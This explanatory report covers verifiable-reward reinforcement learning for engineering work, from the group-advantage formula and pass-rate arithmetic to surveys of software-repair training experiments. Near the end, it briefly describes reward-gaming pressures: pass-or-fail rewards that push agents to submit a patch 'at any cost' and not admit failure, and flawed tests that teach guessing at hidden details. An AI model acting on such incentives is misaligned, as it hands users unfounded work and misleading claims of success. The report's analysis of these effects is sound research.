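# Which engineering skills can be trained with verifiable-reward reinforcement learning, and which resist it

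## How does training with verifiable rewards work, and what does it need from a task?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check. A language model is a neural network that produces text, including code and commands, one short piece (a token) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. During RLVR, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

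Engineering work ranges from correcting one line of code to showing that a landing-gear strut will survive twenty years of landings. RLVR seems well suited to engineering because engineers already test what they build, but how much of this work it can train depends on what a single training step requires. This section therefore begins by describing that step.

### One training step on one bug

Suppose a billing library has a function that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. For 28 February to 1 March 2024, it returns 1 instead of 2. A user has reported the bug, and a maintainer has written a test that calls the function with those dates and fails unless the result is 2.

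Turning this into an exercise requires an instruction, an environment, a start state and a grader. The instruction is the bug report. The environment, which is sealed off from the rest of the machine, contains the library's files and the tools for editing and running them. It can be reset to the start state, in which the files still contain the bug. The grader is a short program that runs the new test and the library's older tests, and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. A known solution, such as the maintainer's own fix, also helps.

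The training program now makes, say, eight fresh copies of the start state. In each copy the model reads the report, searches the files, edits something, perhaps runs the code, and stops. The model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the eight attempts differ even though the weights are identical. One attempt replaces the faulty arithmetic with a call to the programming language's built-in date library. Another adds a rule that every fourth year has an extra day. The rest edit the wrong function, break one of the older tests or run out of steps. The grader passes the first two attempts and fails the other six.

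Those eight scores have to become a change in the weights. The most common recipe today compares each attempt with its siblings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of the model of that name, gives the formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the scores of the whole group. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token in the passing attempts slightly more probable in the context where it occurred, and every token in the failing attempts slightly less so, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the change small, it caps the credit it gives for shifting any one probability and penalizes drift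 away from a reference copy of the model. The next step repeats the process with other exercises.

DeepSeek's team trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. In each step the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, so the full run required roughly 5.3 million graded attempts.

Every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update doesn't identify which edit fixed the bug. If a passing attempt included looking through an irrelevant file, training reinforces that step along with the repair. Only repetition over many attempts separates the useful steps from the irrelevant ones. Differences in length also distort the update. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on a model that operates desktop software, notes that failed attempts often contain more turns because they involve more trial and error, so they weigh more in the update than successes do. Tencent's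 team corrects for this by averaging the scores over turns instead of over attempts.

### Imitation, preference and the origin of the method

The older way to teach the same repair is imitation. Developers give the model the bug report and the maintainer's fix, then adjust the weights to make that fix a more probable output. Imitation needs no grader and works wherever somebody has recorded a good answer. But it rewards resemblance to that answer, and a correct repair may not resemble it. The attempt that called the date library was correct, yet its tokens look nothing like those in the maintainer's patch.

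*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made this argument for programming in general. It argued that scores based on matching tokens had failed to measure whether a complete program works, and that a model trained only to continue correct text accumulates errors when it has to continue its own. *DeepSeek-R1* goes further and argues that human examples limit a model's performance and keep it from finding ways of reasoning that people do not use.

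For work without a right answer, developers have relied on preferences. People, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict the choice. Its prediction is used as the score. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 such pairs, with one of its own language models as the judge. A reward model can score any response, but the score is only an estimate of approval, and long training tends to produce responses that score higher than they should. For this reason, DeepSeek's team kept reward models out of the training on mathematics and code, and in the last stage of training the finished R1, it used the preference reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

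Models were trained with automatic checks of their code before the term RLVR existed. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes two earlier systems, CompCoder (2022), which rewarded code that compiled, and CodeRL, which rewarded code that passed unit tests. CodeRL gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. Its results look modest now. On APPS, a set of programming problems that includes some at competition level, CodeRL solved a little over 2% on the first try and about 20% when allowed a thousand tries.

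*Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on an openly published family of models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its method adapted preference training by replacing the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were mostly in the skills the team had trained. The smaller of the two models in the main comparison rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

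DeepSeek's report, two months later, showed how far the approach could go. R1-Zero had no imitation stage between its general pretraining and RLVR, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For programming problems, the reward came from running the code against test cases. *OR Else* (2026) credits the group comparison to an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath*, and credits R1 with applying it at larger scale. The formula shows why it matters that R1-Zero started at 15.6% and not at zero.

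### Why a group of equal scores teaches nothing

If all eight attempts at the date bug fail, every score equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for every attempt. The bottom is also zero, and programmers usually add a tiny constant there to avoid an undefined result. Every advantage is then zero, and the weights do not change. The same happens if all eight attempts pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a group "silent" and points out that the exercise can still be important. The sample merely contained no contrast between right and wrong attempts. A silent group takes as much computing as one that changes the weights.

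How often this happens follows from two quantities: the pass rate p, meaning the share of the model's attempts that the grader accepts, and the group size G. If the attempts are independent, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches, is whatever remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
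|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So an exercise that the model solves once in a hundred tries yields a signal about 8% of the time with eight attempts and about 47% of the time with 64. The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 99% yields a signal as rarely as one of 1%. At a pass rate of exactly zero, no number of attempts yields a signal. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. This is 3 at a pass rate of 50% and 100 at a pass rate of 1%.

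Researchers have tried several ways around this, each with its own drawback. The best known is in *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system that keeps drawing new exercises and discards those with pass rates of 0 or 1 until the batch is full of mixed groups. *DAPO* also reports that the number of exercises with perfect scores kept growing during training, so someone has to supply harder ones. Discarding keeps the training stable, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size it tends to remove the hard exercises, leaving the model to practise on a narrow band of middling difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at the harder exercises instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies a subtler fault. On exercises that the model fails more than half the time, the filter strengthens the push away from the observed wrong answers more than the pull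 toward the rare right ones, which is inefficient because a bug has a great many wrong fixes.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias, because it inflates the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A single pass among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 2.6 for a single pass among eight. That may be desirable for a rare success, but less so if the grader passed the attempt by mistake. *UI-Mate* omits the division because the amplification can make training unstable.

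Equal scores teach the model nothing when training compares attempts within a group, but this isn't true of all reinforcement learning. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* mentions an alternative that measures each attempt against a constant, so a group with identical scores still changes the weights. If all eight attempts fail, training can then discourage those eight ways of failing, but it still has no success to reinforce. A finer scale helps somewhat more. Under CodeRL's four marks, a group in which some attempts crash and others only fail a test has different scores to compare, though the model learns from them to write code that runs, which may be a long way from handling leap years correctly. The most common remedy is to begin with imitation. Both the finished R1 and Tencent's desktop model were trained to imitate examples before RLVR, so they could already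 handle the format of the work and sometimes succeed when RLVR began.

### What a task must offer

Before anyone spends attempts on an exercise, there is a cheap test of the exercise itself. *UI-Mate* writes it as a condition on the grader R, the start state E0 and a reference completion E*:

R(E0) = 0, R(E*) = 1

The grader must reject the untouched start state and accept a known solution. For the date bug, that means running the tests once on the faulty code and once with the maintainer's fix applied. If the grader accepts the start state, an attempt that does nothing passes, and the group's rewards are likely to be all ones. If it rejects the known solution, the exercise may be impossible, and the rewards will be all zeros. The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same.

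A grader can meet the condition and still wrongly score attempts that fall between the two states. The attempt that gave every fourth year an extra day passes a test about 2024 but is wrong for 2100, which is not a leap year. The maintainer may well have written the fix and the test together, and Tencent's team notes that a reference solution and its grader can miss the same cases. The team therefore uses two probes. One changes a successful result into something plausible but wrong, which the grader should reject. In the leap-year exercise, this could be the four-year rule. The other builds a legitimate solution of a different form, such as the call to the date library, which the grader should accept. Exercises that fail go back for repair, which may change the grader or the instruction.

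A task needs more than a sound grader to be trainable. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes a few seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and it is easy to rank many solutions by quality rather than just mark them right or wrong. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, a short essay excerpted by Willison (2025), writes that an AI system needs an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable to practise something, meaning that it can start again, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically.

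The two lists partly overlap, but Wei describes how answers are checked, while Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, describes the environment in which the model practices. Wei's list doesn't mention starting over, presumably because a mathematics problem, unlike a database in use, never needs resetting. Neither list includes the pass rate, although Wei assumes that the task is "possible to solve" and his ranking property helps when full solutions are rare. Together with the arithmetic above, the two lists give six conditions.

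- Agreed standard: competent people would accept and reject the same results, and somebody can write their standard down as a grader.
- Speed: the score arrives soon after the attempt ends. If each check in the R1-Zero run had taken one minute, and the checks had run one after another, grading alone would have lasted ten years. Parallel machines cut that down, but an update still has to wait for its scores.
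- Cost: an attempt and its check together are cheap enough to repeat by the thousand or the million. Ten minutes of an engineer's attention for each attempt in that same run would have come to almost 900,000 hours.
- Repeatability: every attempt begins from the same state, so that a difference in score reflects a difference in the work.
- Low noise: the score follows the quality of the result, without much luck and without a consistent tilt toward the wrong thing. The *Tulu 3* team tried adding a reward model's scores to its exact checks and got noisier results, and worse ones on school mathematics, than with the checks alone.
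- A pass rate above zero, and below one.

Unlike the other five conditions, the pass rate depends on the model as well as the task, and it changes as the model learns. A task that is too hard for one generation of models to learn from can be ideal for the next, even with the same grader.

The table applies the conditions to six engineering tasks. An interface here means the set of functions through which other programs use a component. Qualifying a part for fatigue means showing that it survives a required number of load cycles without cracking. The entries describe the work as engineers usually do it, and packaging a task well can change some of them.

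| Work | Agreed standard | Speed | Cost | Repeatability | Low noise | Pass rate above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Yes, if a test captures the fault | Seconds to minutes | Low; higher for large codebases | Yes: restore the files | Good, within what the tests cover | Usually |
| Speeding up a routine | Yes: same output, less time | Seconds to minutes | Low | Yes, on identical hardware | Fair: timings vary between runs | Usually, for modest gains |
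| Designing an interface | Partial: experienced engineers disagree | Months, until others build on it | High: needs reviewers or users | Drafts yes, later use no | Poor | Undefined without a pass mark |
| Handling a live outage | Yes for restoring service, less for finding the cause | Minutes to hours | Very high on a real service | No, except in simulation | Fair: some faults clear by themselves | For familiar faults |
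| Running a model-training experiment | Yes, once the target measure is fixed | Hours to weeks | High: specialised chips | Yes, apart from random variation | Fair: small gains drown in chance | For small gains |
| Qualifying a part for fatigue | Yes: a written requirement | Days to months | High: test rigs and specimens | Only with a new specimen each time | Fair: identical parts fail at different times | Yes, for cautious designs |

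Judging by the first column, most of this work looks checkable. The fatigue requirement is, if anything, clearer than the one for the bug, because a crack is harder to dispute than a bug report. But a model can't readily practise fatigue work, because the tests take too long and specimens are limited. Interface design lacks an agreed standard, regardless of how fast or cheap the checking is, since two experienced engineers may prefer different designs for good reasons. A live outage has a fairly clear standard and a tolerable delay, but it can't be repeated in the same way. Calling all of these tasks "hard to verify" obscures the differences between their obstacles, only some of which money or better simulators would remove.

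Software alone shows a similar spread. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than fifty papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and sorted the tasks by the kind of check available. Writing a function from a description can be checked automatically with few resources. Resolving an issue in a full codebase can be checked just as faithfully, but the check takes far more resources, so some of the training systems in their survey replace it with a proxy. Code completion involves fragments that often do not run. For security vulnerabilities, running the code often gives a weak signal or none. Where the check is missing, researchers mostly reward similarity to a reference answer. Masud and colleagues note that for one such task, describing code in words, the score captures overlap in wording more directly than meaning, which is the same weakness that imitation has.

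### Verifier's law as a claim

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. His evidence is that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to check, and AI has so far solved most of them.

This is weaker support than it looks. Wei himself remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore consists almost entirely of easily checked tasks, so it cannot show that progress is slower on tasks that are hard to check.

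Because nobody has a unit of verifiability, the law can only be tested by comparing tasks. If two tasks are similarly difficult and receive the same training effort, performance should improve more on the one with the better check. Evidence against the claim would be equally fast improvement on work that is hard to check, or no improvement after long training on a solvable task that met every condition.

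In an essay on the limits of verifiability, Alperen Keles does not expect any amount of practice to make a model good at splitting large numbers into their prime factors, even though multiplying the proposed factors checks an answer perfectly. No known pattern makes the search much easier than brute force, and a wrong answer gives no hint of how wrong it is. He proposes replacing the criterion of verifiability with "verifiable progress", meaning that one can compare two attempts and learn something from the difference, as in chess or programming but not in factoring.

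Factoring is evidence against the short form of Wei's law. It is weaker evidence against the version with five properties, because factoring lacks the fifth, a way to rank wrong answers. The pass rate p is also a problem. For very large numbers, p is effectively zero, so every attempt in a group fails and the group provides no training signal. Small numbers have a suitable pass rate, but practice on them won't help with large ones if no pattern connects the two. Wei could also reply that factoring very large numbers is not "possible to solve" in any practical sense. That would be a fair reply, but if people decide whether a task was solvable only after training has succeeded or failed, no result can ever count against the law.

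Which skills improve also depends on what the laboratories choose to train. In a 2026 talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said users are "slightly at the mercy" of what the laboratories happen to put into the training mix. The example is chess, where the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 reflected what OpenAI had added to the training data. The *Tulu 3* results fit this on a small scale. HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, is about as checkable as a task can be, since tests grade every answer. But the team left code out of its verifiable training set, and the smaller model's HumanEval score was 83.9 both before and after RLVR. Even when a task has a good check, somebody still has to build the exercises and pay for the attempts. Comparisons of checkable and uncheckable work will therefore overstate the effect of verifiability if they ignore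 where the laboratories spent their effort.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The law rests on the intuition that recognising a good answer takes less work than finding one, and sudoku is the standard example. Wei also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the sum. Following somebody else's data-processing script closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and confirming that a new diet works would take years of trials, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

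He answers that people can often do the hard part of the checking in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and enough test cases make it possible to grade code without reading it. For training, this matters more than whether checking a single solution is easier than producing it, because a grader that takes a week to write may then check thousands of attempts. Even if writing the grader takes more work than producing one solution, the work per attempt can be small.

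Automatic checking works when the question concerns particular cases. A test can quickly check whether a date function returns 2 for 28 February to 1 March 2024. It is harder to establish that the function is right for every pair of dates, and harder still to establish that a billing library has no security holes, because that claim covers every input an attacker might think of and no finite set of tests can settle it. Confirming that a particular hole exists is easy, since one can run the attack and see whether it works, so finding vulnerabilities is a good training task, while writing code without them is a poor one.

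When a solution is hard to check, the grader can sometimes require the model to supply evidence that it is correct. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but deciding whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard unless the person who made the number supplies the factors. A grader can similarly require a working exploit or a machine-checkable proof and reject any submission without one. This will reject some correct work and train the model to produce solutions that are easy to prove, which would be an improvement for some engineering.

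The producer cannot supply the statement to be proved. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification might be harder than training the models. Keles is more specific, arguing that a perfect theorem prover does not provide good theorems about a system, and that two people would never write the same tests for any real one. He concludes that correctness is ultimately subjective. That seems too strong for date arithmetic, where the calendar determines the right answer, but about right for much of the rest of a billing library, such as whether a customer who cancels on the 29th pays for that day or how to round half a cent. A grader will enforce some answer to those questions, and the model will learn that answer whether or not anybody chose it deliberately.

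## Which programming skills have been trained with tests as the reward?

The most common exercise in this research is a larger version of the billing library bug. The model receives a real codebase and a report of a fault in it, then submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the files. It succeeds if the patched code passes the project's hidden tests. Most of the experiments measure progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked issues from open-source Python projects. Unless another benchmark is named, scores below are the percentage of these issues that a model resolves with one submitted patch per issue.

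### From imitation to reinforcement learning

SWE-Gym was the first sizeable collection of such exercises for training. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,438 exercises from 11 Python projects, but their main result came from imitation. They had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempt the exercises, and kept 491 attempts that passed the tests. They then trained Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model from Alibaba, to reproduce those attempts, which raised its score from 7.0% to 20.6%. They used the tests only to choose which attempts the model would imitate, so failed attempts had no effect on its weights.

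The team also trained the model on its own passing attempts, but reported that this "remains ineffective" with general-purpose tools. It helped somewhat under a more scripted workflow. A second model, trained to pick the most promising of several attempts, raised the score to 32.0% without improving the attempts themselves.

Reinforcement learning arrived two months later with Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*. (This is Yuxiang Wei, not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.) They started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's open model, and used the group comparison from the previous section, which papers call GRPO. Their reward avoids the expense of running code by never running any:

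R = −1 if the answer has the wrong format; otherwise R = similarity(model's patch, human patch)

A function in Python's standard library computes the similarity as twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches, which gives a score from 0 to 1. No exercise needs a working copy of the software, so almost any recorded bug fix can be used. The team started with about 11 million accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and kept those that fixed a reported bug. Training ran for 1,600 steps, each with 32 exercises and 16 attempts per exercise, for a total of about 820,000 attempts.

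This reward has the same weakness as imitation. If the maintainer's patch in the leap-year exercise spelled out the full calendar rule, the faulty four-year rule would score well because its text overlaps with the patch, while a correct call to the date library would score badly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions.

The training still worked. To isolate the repair step, the team gave each model the files that needed changing and asked for a single edit. The original Llama fixed 5.4% of the issues and the trained model fixed 34.8%. Much of the gain came from formatting, since the original model produced a usable edit only 12.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% after training. A variant that gave a reward of 1 only for an exact match with the human patch supports this reading. The average reward was still about zero when training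 ended, yet the model fixed 29.0% of the issues, presumably because the penalty of −1 had taught it to write edits that a program could apply. The graded similarity score accounts for the remaining 5.8 points.

The score usually quoted for SWE-RL is 41.0%. For that result, the trained model wrote 500 candidate patches per issue, and a ranking procedure that ran tests chose one to submit. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%.

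The team also measured performance on five kinds of task that the exercises did not include. For comparison, it trained another model by imitation on worked solutions that Llama had generated from the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Task | Benchmark | Original Llama | Imitation | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
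| Using code libraries | BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| Predicting a program's input / output | CRUXEval | 60.5 / 61.9 | 68.4 / 75.1 | 71.6 / 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict / lenient answer format | MATH | 63.2 / 70.9 | 54.0 / 71.7 | 73.7 / 73.7 |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The paper reports improvement on all five skills, which overstates its results. Library use did not change, and general knowledge moved by a third of a point. The 10.5-point gain in mathematics shrinks to 2.8 points when the grading accepts another common answer format. The model improved greatly at predicting what a program does, but the imitation model made most of the same gain. The table supports the claim that training on bug fixes alone left the other skills intact, while the imitation model got worse at several.

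### Long attempts and rare successes

In SWE-RL the model reads its material once and writes one answer, whereas an engineer would look around, run something, read the error and try again. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on that whole process in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. The model worked as an agent, issuing a command, receiving the output and choosing the next command, often for dozens of turns.

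The team began with 21,336 exercises and kept 7,249, discarding, among others, any whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs. The untrained model scored only 11.4%, mostly because it wrote malformed commands. So the team first had it attempt every exercise ten times and trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed, which raised its score to 20.5%. They then used reinforcement learning with the *DAPO* recipe, again with ten attempts per exercise. Each attempt earned 1 if all the tests passed and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for excessive length that rose from 0 at a set number of turns to 1 at the maximum. The score reached 35.7% after the first stage and 39.0% after a second, which allowed twice as many turns and used a different selection of exercises.

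The second stage looks less useful on newer issues. On two monthly sets the team kept out of training, scores went from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%. Both changes were well within the error margins. The first stage had improved scores on both sets by 10 points or more.

Other teams had discarded attempts that hit the length limit, treating them as noise. Golubev and colleagues noticed that many of these attempts came from an agent repeating the same action in a loop. Discarding them removes the penalty for looping, so looping can become more common.

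Training with tests as the reward depends on some attempts passing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed training run in which a 14-billion-weight model practised on about 280 issues with a pass-or-fail reward. It attributes the failure partly to how hard and sparse the task is. In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed that sparseness with hints. When Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct failed one of their 817 exercises, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used the correct patch and the error output to write a plan, explain the mistake and identify where to edit. Qwen then tried again with this advice in view. The team paired each passing attempt with a failing attempt at the same exercise, and training made the passing one more probable relative to the failing one. They collected all the attempts before training, so the model never practised with its updated weights.

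The score rose from 9.4% to 22.4%, but little of that seems due to the hints, which raised the share of successful practice attempts only from 16.9% to 20.3%. The model scored 19.8% when trained without any hinted attempts and 20.8% when trained simply to imitate passing attempts. Both scores differ from 22.4% by less than the paper's margin of error, about 3.5 points either way. Some of the practice attempts also came from Claude, so part of the gain over the starting model may come from learning from a teacher rather than from reinforcement learning. The better evidence for hints is that the gap between the models trained with and without them widened with more tries. Given 32 tries per issue, the model trained with hints solved 38.4% of the issues and the one trained without them solved 34.2%.

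### Larger supplies of exercises

By 2026 the starting models were stronger, and researchers had turned to the supply of exercises. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a bug report. Its system deletes the code for a working feature in an open-source codebase and asks the agent to rebuild the feature from a description of its behaviour. Tests derived from the original code grade the result. The human solutions changed a median of 142 lines. The team used 5,545 of these exercises, in 23 programming languages, to train MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, using GRPO, a pass-or-fail reward and 32 attempts per exercise.

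MiMo-V2.5 improved on all five outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, which involves fixing issues, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks. On ProgramBench, which requires writing entire programs, the share that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. The training exercises involved rebuilding a missing feature, which differs from all of these tasks, so the gains are better evidence of general programming skill than gains on tasks like the exercises would be. Adding exercises brought diminishing returns, since a run on 1,000 had already reached 17.6% on DeepSWE. A run on 8,000 unchecked exercises did worse than one on 3,000 that had passed quality checks.

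Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, had the model write its own exercises. Qwen3.5-9B alternates between setting repair tasks in real codebases and solving them. Between rounds, a larger model condenses the record of its attempts into notes on recurring failures and successful habits, and the next exercises target those. Its reward for solving gives partial credit:

r = λ₁ · [every test passes] + λ₂ · (share of broken tests repaired) + λ₃ · (share of working tests still working)

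The λs are fixed weights. An attempt that changes nothing gets the last term in full, so a clumsy fix that breaks other things can score lower than no fix at all. Three rounds of 12,000 exercises raised the model's score from 42.6% to 50.4%. When the 9-billion-weight model wrote the notes itself, the score was 49.8%, so using the larger model mattered little. Two more rounds added only 1.6 points, which the team attributes to a fixed pool of codebases running out of new material. The team also adapted R-Zero, an earlier self-training method that rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. After three rounds, that model scored 41.8%, slightly below where it started. The methods differ in other ways, but this result fits the view that self-made exercises need an outside check.

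In the most recent experiment, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched SWE-Gym for tests that reject correct fixes. They confirmed each suspected case by writing a correct fix and running the tests on it. Among exercises that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight tries, 74% had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The team then used GRPO to train the same model on two sets of 512 equally difficult exercises, one from the original collection and one from the audited collection. Over three repetitions, the model trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more complex issues.

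Dropping only the exercises that the model never solves brought no such gain. Those exercises hardly affected the weights anyway, because the attempts at them all earned the same reward. The flawed exercises that the model sometimes solved caused the damage, and they supplied a fifth of the groups that changed the weights. On these exercises, the model learns to match some detail of the human fix that it was never told about.

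### How much of the gain is reinforcement learning?

Four of the projects also measured an imitation stage or an imitation baseline, so their scores can be split between imitation and reinforcement learning. The last row comes from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which trained on 230 of the SWE-bench Verified issues and tested on the other 270.

| Experiment | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Difference between the last two |
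|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, repair step only | 5.4 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 5.2 |
| Golubev and colleagues | 11.4 | 20.5 | 39.0 | 18.5 |
| Da and colleagues | 9.4 | 20.8 | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | 31.9 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 7.8 |

The second row is the cleanest comparison because it involved no stronger model. But it compares one pass of imitation with more than a hundred rounds of reinforcement learning, so some of the 18.5-point difference may come from the extra training rather than the method. In the last row, a reward for correctness alone reached 39.6%. The remaining 3.4 points came with an added reward for verification and finer credit assignment within each attempt.

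Training an agent to imitate a stronger model can improve it as much as reinforcement learning does. Golubev and colleagues list agents that other teams trained this way, and the scores of two of them rose from 14.3% to 40.2% and from 6.4% to 38.0%. Reinforcement learning may therefore be the harder way for a small laboratory to reach the same score. A developer whose model is already the strongest has more reason to use reinforcement learning, because it has no stronger model to imitate.

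Reinforcement learning may not be the best way for a model to learn from its own attempts. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 exercises, once with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and once with self-retrospection. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates and fell to 46.0% by update 90. Self-retrospection reached 49.2% after 20 updates and took much less time.

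None of the before-and-after gains here proves that the model learned from the test results, because researchers have raised some models' mathematics scores even with random rewards, as Zhang and colleagues note. Their own experiment provides stronger evidence because it compares two training sets that differ mainly in the accuracy of their tests. The more accurate tests added two or three points. That is much less than the headline gains, but it measures only the difference between fair tests and somewhat unfair ones.

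### What the exercises practise

In all of these exercises, the model edits existing code to meet a stated requirement, but the exercises differ in how much of the surrounding work it must do. SWE-RL's prompt already contains the files that need changing, along with some that don't, so the model only has to find the fault within them. It never sees the result of running anything. An agent like the one Golubev's team trained starts with the issue and a command line. It has to search the codebase, and it can run the existing tests or write new ones. *CodeMidas* also requires the model to build a feature and choose its internal structure, although the tests don't measure the quality of that structure.

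An agent practices recovering from errors only before it submits a patch, when a command fails and it sees the message. *FC-SWE* (2026) adds practice after submission by showing the model the verdict and diagnostic output on its failed patch and training it to write a better one. This is closer to responding to a reviewer than to catching one's own mistake, because an engineer with a newly reported bug has no hidden tests to consult.

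This training leaves out other parts of the job. Someone else has already chosen the problem and described it. Nobody has to run the patched software afterwards, because the training system discards the environment once it has the score. A patch that will be hard to maintain gets the same reward as a tidy one if both pass the tests, and the maintainers might not accept either.

Training with tests also leaves out agreeing on requirements, and this gap is more awkward because the agent has to guess what the tests demand. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests of a set of SWE-Gym exercises and found that 55% of the exercises had tests that could reject a correct fix. In about half of these cases, the test demanded behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. A person would write to the maintainer, but the agent can't ask, and training rewards the guesses that happen to be right. The model had been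 failing such exercises because it lacked information, not programming skill. When the team added the missing requirement to the issue, the model solved them about two more times in eight attempts on average, and in one exercise a single added sentence raised its successes from zero to seven out of eight.

Golubev and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to submit something "at any cost", because admitting that it has no solution earns no more than submitting a wrong patch.

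### What agents do differently after training

The earliest recorded change is that agents repeat themselves less. Before training, the SWE-Gym model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the SWE-bench Verified issues. Imitating the teachers made this less common. For SWE-RL, the evidence is a handful of transcripts in which the model questions its first assumption or considers another approach. These are suggestive, but the team didn't count how often this happened.

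Ye and colleagues found that the number of distinct searches and file readings before the agent's first edit rose from 27 to 40 between early and late training. The share of the agent's code that had already appeared in its reasoning rose from 36% to 63%. After its last edit, the agent ran an average of 2.5 different checks, up from 2.0. The agent also read more on three outside benchmarks, but the change in checking varied between them. The number of different checks rose from 2.0 to 2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but barely changed on ProgramBench.

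There is some evidence that the agent's new habit of checking its work improved its scores. Among attempts at the same exercise by the same version of the model, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own check passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). The difference for extra reading was 0.7 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The result for checking is still only a correlation, since an agent may be more inclined to write a check when the work is going well.

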